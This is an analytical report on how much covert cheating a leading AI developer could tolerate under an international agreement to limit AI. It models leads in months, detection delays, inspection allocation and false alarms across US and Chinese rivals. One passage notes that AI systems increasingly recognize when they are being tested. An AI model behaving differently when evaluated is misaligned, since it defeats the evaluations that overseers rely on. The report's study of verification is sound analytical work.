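# How much cheating on AI limits a leader can tolerate when several states and firms compete

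## Background: the lead, the margin and the case of one rival

States that join an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) restrict their own development of AI systems on condition that others do the same. Most proposals focus on the United States and China. Their supporters want to slow work that could end in catastrophic misuse or in a loss of human control over AI. The usual objection is that a state that holds back may lose its position to one that only pretends to.

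That objection matters most to the leader, the state or firm with the most capable AI. Its lead is the number of months a rival would need, at the normal pace of the most advanced developers (the frontier), to reach the leader's present capability. But a rival that cheats for a while before the leader finds out and reacts may close only part of that lead. The leader's tolerance is the amount of undetected cheating it will accept while staying in the agreement.

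### What an agreement could restrict

Limits on AI most often apply to training runs, in which thousands of specialized chips work for weeks or months to fit a model to a very large body of data. Running the finished model, called inference, also requires chips but can be done with far fewer. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, and analysts often measure it in equivalents of the H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses as its test case a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a fixed quantity of computation and would ban large runs that were undeclared and unmonitored.

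An agreement could also cover how many chips a state owns, where they are and who may make more. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that limits on compute alone would not last, because progress also comes from better algorithms and data. If researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, a fixed ceiling on compute restrains progress less and less. Scher would therefore restrict some AI research as well, but leaves open which research. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new capabilities from extra computation at inference, without a new training run for anyone to declare.

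### How inspectors could find violations, and what they would miss

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. States can use satellites and spies without the inspected state's permission, but most other methods require that state to open its data centers, records or staff to outsiders. Chips are the best input to monitor because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide.

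Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must check that a state's declared uses of compute are what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. For declared data centers, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of the work its chips have done and inspectors re-run a sample on machines that both sides trust. If the results match the register, the operator can show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues would add security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, and sensors that record, for example, power use. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of this equipment. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence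 work are available now, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Undeclared work is harder to find. A covert project is AI development that breaks an agreement and is hidden from those who check compliance. Its owners would keep it out of registered data centers for as long as they could. Scher and Thiergart advise tracking chips from the factory onward instead of hunting for secret buildings, partly because advances in distributed training may let developers spread a large run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

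Scher ranks secret data centers as the most difficult challenge, and very small ones may be impossible to find. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken less than eight H100 equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But Scher adds that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a project to advance the frontier needs more chips and is easier to detect. For now, the cheating that inspectors are least likely to find is probably also the slowest.

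In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear nonproliferation, arms limitation and test bans. Weaker predecessors did fail. The early nonproliferation system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

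### The standard of adequate verification

American arms controllers accepted some uncertainty from such gaps. In January 1988 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Belcher (1988), in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*, reports that Nitze conceded the Soviet Union might hide some missiles on its territory and that no verification regime could rule this out. But a hidden force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and without flight tests its owners would trust it less every year.

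*Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the 2010 Senate committee report on the New START treaty, records the definition of effective verification that Nitze gave in that debate. If the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively" and deny the violator any benefit. For AI, verification is adequate if it reveals cheating that matters in time to deny the cheater its benefit. A regime can meet this standard even if it misses small breaches, but not if it finds every breach too late to respond. Daley makes the same point about AI, writing that a regime supplies "information, not a warning" if it discovers a forbidden model only after its makers have trained and copied it.

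The New START debate also shows how spare strength can substitute for inspection. The Secretary of Defense told the committee that Russia could not cheat on the treaty to a militarily significant degree. The reasons were the verification regime and the American force itself. Submarines at sea would survive however many extra warheads Russia deployed, and the United States could respond by loading more warheads onto its own missiles.

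The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper on the strategic arms treaty of that year, used a different test from Nitze's. It considered verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter the other side from a significant violation. That chance can be fairly low. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an AI agreement as a game in which a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time. With those assumed payoffs, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A leader that relies on deterrence therefore needs its rival to weigh the payoffs correctly, whereas Nitze's test protects the leader even if the rival misjudges them.

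Secretary of State James Baker tightened the standard in 1992. He wanted verification to also detect patterns of marginal violations, even where they posed no immediate risk, according to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The INF record suggests why one might want both tests. Hafemeister, who had worked on the treaties as a Senate staff member, reviewed six Soviet violations, including two missiles left at a base after they should have been removed. He judged that none was militarily significant and that most came from sloppiness or disputes over procedure.

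How much risk is acceptable is a political choice that these definitions don't settle. In early 1963, Daley notes, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, but seismologists had set neither number.

### The one-rival rule

When a lead measured in months is at stake, Nitze's standard becomes simple arithmetic. The rule below is this report's own simplification and is not taken from any treaty or published model.

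Take a leader that keeps to the agreement and a single rival that starts a covert project. Every month the project runs, it removes a certain number of months from the lead. This is the closing speed, *c*. If the agreement has halted the leader, a closing speed of 1 means that the covert project advances at the frontier's normal pace, and 0.5 means that it manages half that pace, as a project short of chips and staff might. The leader discovers the project after a detection delay of *D* months. It then needs a response time of *R* months before its answer takes effect, whether that answer is to restart its own development or to force the project to close. The project goes on running in the meantime. So by the time the answer bites, a lead that began at *L* months has shrunk to

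*L* − *c* × (*D* + *R*).

The leader will also have a part of the lead that it is unwilling to lose in any circumstances. Call this the reserve, *S*. Cheating is tolerable as long as what remains of the lead is no smaller than the reserve, which after rearrangement gives

*c* × (*D* + *R*) ≤ *L* − *S*.

The left side is how much of the lead cheating uses up, and the right side is the margin, the most that cheating can use up before the leader is worse off in a way it cares about.

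The running example is a state called rival A.

| Quantity | Symbol | Rival A |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the rival | *L* | 12 months |
| Reserve | *S* | 3 months |
| Margin | *L* − *S* | 9 months |
| Closing speed | *c* | 0.5 |
| Detection delay | *D* | 8 months |
| Response time | *R* | 4 months |
| Cost of cheating | *c* × (*D* + *R*) | 6 months |

Cheating shortens the lead by 6 months, which is tolerable because the margin is 9. When the response takes effect, A is still 6 months behind, and the leader has 3 months to spare above its reserve. With everything else unchanged, cheating would stop being tolerable if detection took more than 14 months, if the closing speed exceeded 0.75, or if the lead were less than 9 months.

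A month spent arguing over how to respond to a discovery does as much harm as a month's delay in making it. Harack and colleagues distinguish between when a state applies a rule, when it commits itself to a record of what it did, when the other side can check that record, and when enforcement happens. Time can be lost between any of these steps. Leaders make the political choice about risk when they set the reserve. A more nervous leader with a reserve of 7 months would have a margin of only 5 months and would have to reject the same agreement, even with the same inspectors.

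The closest published condition to this rule is in Gan's model. A paused leader stays ahead of a cheating follower if detecting the cheating and carrying out a response takes less time in total than the follower needs to catch up, or if the pause is due to end before the follower would catch up. Gan sets no reserve, so the leader counts as safe until the follower draws level. Rival A, closing a 12-month gap at half speed, would take 24 months to draw level. This rule's reserve lowers the limit to 18 months.

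### Where the rule is weak

The lead is an estimate, and one number may not capture it. Gan separates the gap in capability from the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) and from the catch-up time, and these can differ considerably. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first about 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, but diffusion dwindles as the gap closes. Closing a six-month lag in twelve months means an average closing speed of 0.5, as in the running example. The 81 percent, however, is an output of the paper's model, and nobody has measured it. Tests of the rival's models are also a doubtful guide, since Scher notes that AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and inspectors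 cannot test a model they do not know exists. With rival A, the leader can tolerate having overestimated its lead by at most 3 months.

Detection delay is similarly uncertain. If 8 months is only the average, and discovery is equally likely in every month that the project runs, there is about a 17 percent chance that the project goes undiscovered for more than 14 months, by which time the margin is gone. A cautious leader would use a delay in the rule that is long enough for inspectors to very probably discover the project within it.

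Closing speed is the input most likely to get worse. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing while both sides observe a pause, so a covert project that starts later has more chips and a frontier that has not moved. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. Those times imply average closing speeds of roughly 0.5, 0.7 and 1.05. If the same speeds applied to rival A, which is a rough assumption, the lead lost to cheating would rise from 6 months to about 8.4 and then to more than 12. The arrangement would pass in its first year, barely pass at the end of it, and fail after two years, when cheating would bring A level with the leader or past it, even though the inspectors were no slower than before.

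AI that does AI research would have a similar effect. In Gan's scenario, research with the same compute runs ten times as fast at the top of the capability scale as at the bottom. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. A covert project would then need chips but hardly any human experts, the people most likely to reveal it. Detection would take longer, and the project would advance further in each month before it was detected.

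The rule can also give the wrong answer with perfect inputs, because it assumes that the leader fears losing its position. Some leaders may instead fear that any rival will build a system that escapes control or puts a weapon of mass destruction within reach, and being ahead does not prevent that. Suppose the dangerous level of capability is 5 months of normal progress above rival A's current level. While the leader is halted, A's covert project advances by 6 months before the leader's response takes effect, so A passes the dangerous level while still 6 months behind the leader.

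How much this matters depends on whether the leader can neutralize a danger that arises elsewhere. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month mutual pause reduces the probability of catastrophe to 7 percent if the first country to complete its program ends the danger from both. If the follower's program instead continues to completion, the probability is 79 percent. Both figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. A leader that fears catastrophe from a rival's program should measure how far that program is from becoming dangerous and disregard its own lead.

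The rule also assumes that A is the only rival. The leader therefore has one margin to watch, its inspectors have one country to search, and only A can be cheating.

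## Who competes and how far apart they are

In December 2026 the leader has many rivals, most of them companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as American firms at the frontier. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also build their own models. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others also maintain model families.

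New competitors can appear with little warning. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0. By the end of the month, the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, so inspectors who tracked only American chips could have missed the project.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, talented labs chasing the frontier. The research institute Epoch AI gave Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025 by the French company Mistral, a score that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed about eight months earlier, but that is one uncertain result from a year and a half ago. Britain is a special case because Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Japan and South Korea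 matter mainly for their part in making advanced chips. The main public comparisons are between American and Chinese models and give no lag for Japan, South Korea, India or the Gulf states. If Anthropic is right about who is chasing the frontier, these states are further behind than China.

### China's lag in months

The usual way to measure a lag is to take the follower's best model, find when the leader first reached the same score, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch does this with an index that combines many tests. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in scores through December 2025.

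The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) adapts a method that psychologists use to mark exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

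CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

Other estimates overlap with these. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China 3 to 12 months behind. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the lag could grow to as much as 9 months.

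The gap looks much smaller as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart (Caixin Global, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast the scores were rising, and the percentages depend heavily on which tests go into the average.

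### Why the measures disagree

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is stronger. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 percent on three mathematics tests, within a point of Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80. An average of mostly saturated tests would make the two models look nearly equal.

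Developers can also choose tests on which their models do well. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI found that it was eight months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because it committed to a list of tests in advance and some of them were not public. However, CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments.

The lag also varies by skill. ChinaTechNews reports that GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models program on their own, and that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst took the arrival of Moonshot's Kimi as a sign that this success was not a one-off. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was well below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3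 scored 32 percent on one set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading American models scored 76 percent. Those models achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which gives an attacker full control of the target, in 20 of the tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. A leader that mainly fears cyberattacks should therefore measure its lead in hacking and not on a general index.

Uneven release dates add further error. A follower's score rarely equals any of the leader's, so an analyst has to compare it with the leader's next higher score, the next lower one, or a smooth line fitted through them all, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Epoch gives DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, a score of 139.3. On Epoch's list of frontier models, OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 had reached 142.7 in December. R1 was one month behind o1 and four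 months behind o1-mini, and a straight line between the two puts it about three months behind. The choice of method alone therefore changes the lag by about three months, which is all the error that rival A's leader can tolerate.

None of these methods covers models that outsiders cannot test. The true American lead is longer than the public one if American labs are withholding stronger models, and shorter if Chinese labs are. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs, which used to publish most of their models, now seem to be keeping their best ones private. Even outsiders who are given access may be unable to publish much of what they learn. The evaluator METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.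 A foreign government would presumably be shown less than METR was.

Some of China's progress may come from American models. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on them, though *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts do not think this is the only explanation for the progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese labs could do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States. It argues that a country thinking of slowing down should ask how large the gap would be if it did. If the leader halted, it would release no new models to copy, so a rival that relies on copying might catch up more slowly than its present lag suggests.

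### How much progress a month contains

Time horizons are another way to compare models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that it can complete with a given reliability, often 50 percent. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis of METR's results, horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the models of a leader *m* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long as its rivals' models can. The same analysis cites an older METR estimate of seven months for the doubling time.

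| Lead | Ratio of task lengths, 7-month doubling | Ratio of task lengths, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

A six-month lead now represents almost as much progress as a twelve-month lead did at the older rate. However, METR (2026) cautioned in January that its error bars had usually been about a factor of two in each direction and were wider for the newest models. A factor of two equals 3.6 months of progress at the current pace, although errors partly cancel when METR compares two models.

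A shorter lag may not mean that the follower is catching up. If the frontier speeds up and followers stay equally far behind in capability, their lag in months shrinks. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch's index. At that rate, the seven-month average lag of Chinese models would be worth about 8 points. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by only four months, yet Epoch found that the gap was still 8 points. These figures fit the pattern of a faster frontier, but they are weak evidence by themselves because the two comparisons cover different sets of models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about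 twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Faster AI progress can make an agreement unacceptable to the leader even if the gap in capability and the quality of inspection stay the same. Suppose the frontier's normal pace doubles while rival A stays equally far behind in capability. The leader's 12-month lead becomes a 6-month lead, and its margin falls from 9 months to 3. Detection and response take as long as before, so if A's covert project has sped up too, A can still gain 6 months by cheating. That exceeds the leader's margin, so the leader should refuse an agreement it could have accepted before.

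### The gap in compute

The American advantage is much larger in chips than in models. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

These figures are not shares of world compute. The Huawei figure leaves out both the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves and the American chips that Chinese firms buy, smuggle or rent abroad. Anthropic gives no figures for Europe, India, the Gulf states or America's Asian allies.

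A lead in compute also doesn't reliably show how many months ahead the leader is. Epoch estimates, speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, about 16 times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Yet when Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, its score was about seven months behind the American frontier. Compute may be a better guide to how fast a follower could catch up than to how far behind it is. A state with an eleventh of the leader's compute can stay close as long as it can learn from the leader's models, but it would probably advance slowly in a covert project of its own.

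### The leads of firms, states and alliances

The leading firm is usually only a short time ahead of the next, and the leader often changes. On Epoch's list, Google overtook OpenAI on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI regained the lead on April 16. Near the end of that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150, with overlapping error ranges. If scores rise 14 points a year, the four-point gap between first and third equals about three and a half months of progress. If only one of these firms stopped, its American competitors would probably pass it before any Chinese firm did.

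The American lead over China is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, whoever made them, so neither country's position depends on a single company. Gul argues that China's many developers leave it with no single point of failure and make surprises more likely. In late 2025 the top models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were within one point of each other on Epoch's index, a difference equal to less than a month of progress at the frontier. American inspectors in China would therefore have to watch several companies that were about equally far behind the United States.

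Adding Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands to the American side does little for its lead in models but strengthens its lead in chips, because their companies make parts of the chip supply chain that China has yet to replace. Anthropic treats the lead of the United States and that of "democracies" as interchangeable. The two are the same only while the allies act together, and an ally may still worry about how far it trails the United States even when the alliance is ahead of everyone else.

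### Whether the American lead can grow

In a May paper, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and argued that policy could extend it to 12 to 24 months by 2028. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and the advantage compounds as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs have stayed close only because they get around export controls and copy American models. It expects the gap to widen if the United States stops both, and China to be only a few months behind in 2028 if it does not. Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its competitors, and CAISI's measurements since May do not yet show the gap widening.

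How much cheating a leader can tolerate depends heavily on how long its lead is. The table below keeps rival A's closing speed at 0.5 and the leader's reserve at 3 months.

| Basis for the lead | Lead | Margin | Longest tolerable detection and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 5 months | 10 months |
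| Anthropic, 2028, low end | 12 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Anthropic, 2028, high end | 24 months | 21 months | 42 months |

In the running example, detecting cheating and responding to it takes 12 months. All three measured leads are too short for that, but both of the leads Anthropic hopes for are long enough.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding mostly disputes how much a lead of some months matters, and doesn't offer a different estimate of its length. Ding doubts that the next two years will decide the competition, because Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper says 2028. Ding also argues that inventing a technology is different from putting it to use. Electricity took decades to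 transform armed forces, and Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate despite having strong domestic suppliers. Tighter export controls could also push China to build its own chip industry and make it less willing to cooperate on safety, including on verification devices inside chips.

The evidence of faster progress since May weakens Ding's doubts about timing, but not the argument about adoption, because an army would still have to reorganize to use better models. That argument is weakest for cyberattacks, where a state could use a new model almost at once, though Ding is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. A leader that accepted Ding's view could set a much smaller reserve. With no reserve, a six-month lead would be just enough to cover the six months lost to rival A's cheating.

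## Several rivals that cheat separately

Suppose the leader also faces rival B, a state just 6 months behind it. A and B each run a covert project and share nothing with each other. The leader can accept an agreement only if the one-rival rule holds against each rival.

### The tightest margin

Under that rule, detection and response together can take at most (*L* − *S*) / *c* months, which is 18 months for A. B's margin is 3 months, so at the same closing speed its limit is 6 months. If inspectors work equally fast everywhere, they have to meet the shorter limit. In the running example, detection and response take 12 months, which is fast enough for A, but by then B would have caught up with the leader.

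The rival with the smallest margin therefore sets the standard for the others. Gains by separate rivals do not combine. If A and B both cheat for 12 months, each advances by 6, and the leader ends up level with B and 6 months ahead of A. Adding more rivals leaves the 6-month limit unchanged unless one of them has a shorter limit. Under this rule, more rivals are a problem only because a larger group is more likely to include one that is close behind. China is such a rival. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes it stays about 7 months behind the United States, which would put its limit at 8 months.

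The rival with the smallest margin does not always have the shortest limit, because some rivals close the gap faster than others. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind and would catch a halted leader in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. Its average closing speed would then rise from 0.5 to about 1.4, and Gan calculates that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At that speed, A's limit would be 6.6 months, almost as short as B's original limit, even though A's margin is three times as large.

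Extra states can also slow the response if they all have a say in it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, initially puts only the United States and China on its executive council. The two countries would also seek assurance that nobody else was advancing, but the drafters want few parties involved in decisions so that members can respond quickly.

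### The chance that at least one rival succeeds

Even if inspectors usually keep cheating within the limit, they will sometimes fail, and each additional rival gives them another chance to fail. Let *q* be the probability that a rival cheats during the agreement, and *d* the probability that inspectors catch a cheating rival in time for the leader to protect its reserve. The probability that a given rival cheats successfully is then *q*(1 − *d*), and the probability that it does not is 1 − *q*(1 − *d*).

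If the rivals act independently, the probability that none of them succeeds is the product of these terms. The joint risk, the probability that at least one rival cheats and inspectors fail to catch it in time, is

1 − [1 − *q*₁(1 − *d*₁)] × [1 − *q*₂(1 − *d*₂)] × …,

with one bracket for each rival. For *n* identical rivals this becomes 1 − [1 − *q*(1 − *d*)]ⁿ. The table assumes that each rival has a 20 percent chance of cheating. Both that figure and the 90 percent detection rate are illustrative.

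| Number of rivals | Joint risk with 90% detection | Detection needed to keep the joint risk at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 90% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 98% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 99% |

When the risk from each rival is small, five rivals together pose nearly five times the risk of one. To keep the total risk the same as with one rival, inspectors can miss only about one cheating rival in 50, instead of one in 10.

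They could do this by combining the six largely independent layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose. If the layers were fully independent and equally good, each would need only a 32 percent chance of catching a violation for the six together to have a 90 percent chance. Raising each to 48 percent would raise the combined chance to 98 percent. A weakness common to several layers, such as staff too frightened to talk to anyone, would make the real combined chance lower.

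### False alarms

Inspectors can also suspect a state that has complied. Suppose they review each of five rivals four times a year, and each review has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With a single rival it would be 19 percent. To get back to 19 percent with five rivals, inspectors would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 percent per review while also trying to catch more real cheating.

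Inspectors searching for secret AI data centers would find many ordinary buildings that resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a data center with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, as do some cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories. A data center with 1,000 H100 equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. One with 100 fits in a shipping container and uses about as much power as a single ordinary commercial customer, of which there are millions. Inspectors would have more of these buildings to rule out with each country they added to the search.

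The easiest way to miss less cheating is to act on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows how this can backfire even with a single inspected state. In one of the models, false alarms are costly to both sides and the inspector may choose not to inspect. If the inspector expected full compliance, it would stay away to avoid false alarms, and the state could then cheat safely. The state therefore cheats some of the time, with a probability *q* given by

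1/*q* = 1 + *k* × *d*/*α*.

Here *α* is the false alarm rate, and *k* is the harm the inspector avoids by catching a violation, divided by the harm it suffers from a false alarm. If *k* is 1, the detection rate is 90 percent and the false alarm rate is 5 percent, the state cheats about 5 percent of the time. If the inspector raised the detection rate to 98 percent but its false alarm rate rose to 25 percent, the state would cheat about 20 percent of the time.

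Avenhaus finds that an inspector who always inspects can get the state to comply by choosing a suitable threshold for raising an alarm and credibly announcing it in advance. A leader with several rivals would have to make that promise to all of them and keep it after a run of false alarms.

### Dividing the inspectors

A leader with a fixed number of inspectors would also have to divide them. Researchers often assume that each extra inspector adds less than the one before. A simple formula with this property is

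*d* = 1 − e^(−*x*),

where *x* is the inspection effort devoted to a rival. An effort of 2.3 gives 90 percent detection. Split evenly among five rivals, the same effort gives 0.46 each, and detection falls to 37 percent. If each rival still has a 20 percent chance of cheating, the joint risk rises to 49 percent.

Five times the effort would restore 90 percent detection everywhere, but the joint risk would still be 9.6 percent. Cutting it to 2 percent would take about 8.5 times the original effort, or about 20 times with ten rivals. The required effort grows faster than the number of rivals because the leader must inspect more states and inspect each one more thoroughly.

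An inspector with fixed resources and two states to watch should not always split its effort evenly, according to *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004). The inspector should spread its effort over both states if each unit of effort adds less than the last, but should pick one state at random and concentrate on it if each unit adds more.

Suppose full effort in one country gives a 90 percent chance of detection. Under the formula above, splitting the inspectors evenly between two countries gives a 68 percent chance in each, while sending them all to one country at random gives each only a 45 percent chance. But in some investigations a small team learns almost nothing, because it cannot search a whole site before the evidence moves. If half the effort gave only a 22.5 percent chance, the random choice would be twice as likely as the even split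 to detect cheating in each country. The random choice works only if the states don't know it in advance, since the one left out could otherwise cheat freely.

Some inspection work covers every rival at once. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors who track new chips from these few factories do not need a separate team for each country that might buy the chips. If a country has its own chip industry, they would have to watch its factories too.

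Chips that have already left the factory are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. All the rivals' covert projects would have to share that million at most, so each would have fewer chips if there were more projects.

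In Gan's model, the pace of a developer's own research grows with the square root of its compute. Five projects that split a fixed stock of hidden chips equally would each advance at about 45 percent of the pace of a single project that had them all. This split may help the leader only a little in practice, because most of the follower's early progress in the model comes from knowledge spreading from the leader, which requires no hidden chips.

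### How many rivals inspection can deter

The joint risks above keep *q* at 20 percent however good the inspectors are. A state that expects to be found out has less reason to cheat. In a version of Avenhaus's model without false alarms, a state complies if the probability of detection exceeds

gain / (gain + penalty),

where the gain is what successful cheating adds to the value of complying, and the penalty is what discovery takes away from it. The payoffs Gan assumes put the gain at 0.7 and the penalty at 1.5, which gives the threshold of 32 percent mentioned earlier.

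By that standard, spreading the inspectors over five rivals works well. They catch each cheating rival only 37 percent of the time, but this is enough to deter all five, so the joint risk falls from 49 percent to zero. The same effort is barely enough to deter six rivals. Adding a seventh lowers detection to 28 percent, and cheating becomes the better choice for every one of them. If all seven cheat, at least one is almost certain to succeed.

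Rivals also differ in how much inspection it takes to deter them. *施設に対する査察資源の最適割当を考慮した査察ゲーム* (Hohzaki, 2006), a Japanese paper on how to allocate inspectors, gives an example with two states, X with four sites to inspect and Y with three. X stands to gain 3 from cheating and lose 5 if inspectors find out, so an inspection budget of 3.5 is enough to deter it. Y stands to gain 4 and lose only 3, and deterring it takes 6.8. Only a budget above 10.3, the sum of the two, stops all cheating. With a budget of 10, X still cheats every time and Y some of the time.

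Hohzaki criticizes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, for having long allocated inspections by measures such as the number of nuclear facilities. In the example, that approach would give X more than Y, although Y is harder to deter. Y's share would reach 6.8 only with a budget of almost 16. Hohzaki argues that inspectors should instead consider how likely a state is to cheat and how much harm its cheating would do. Hohzaki (2007), in *An inspection game with multiple inspectees*, extends the analysis to several countries, each pursuing its own interest.

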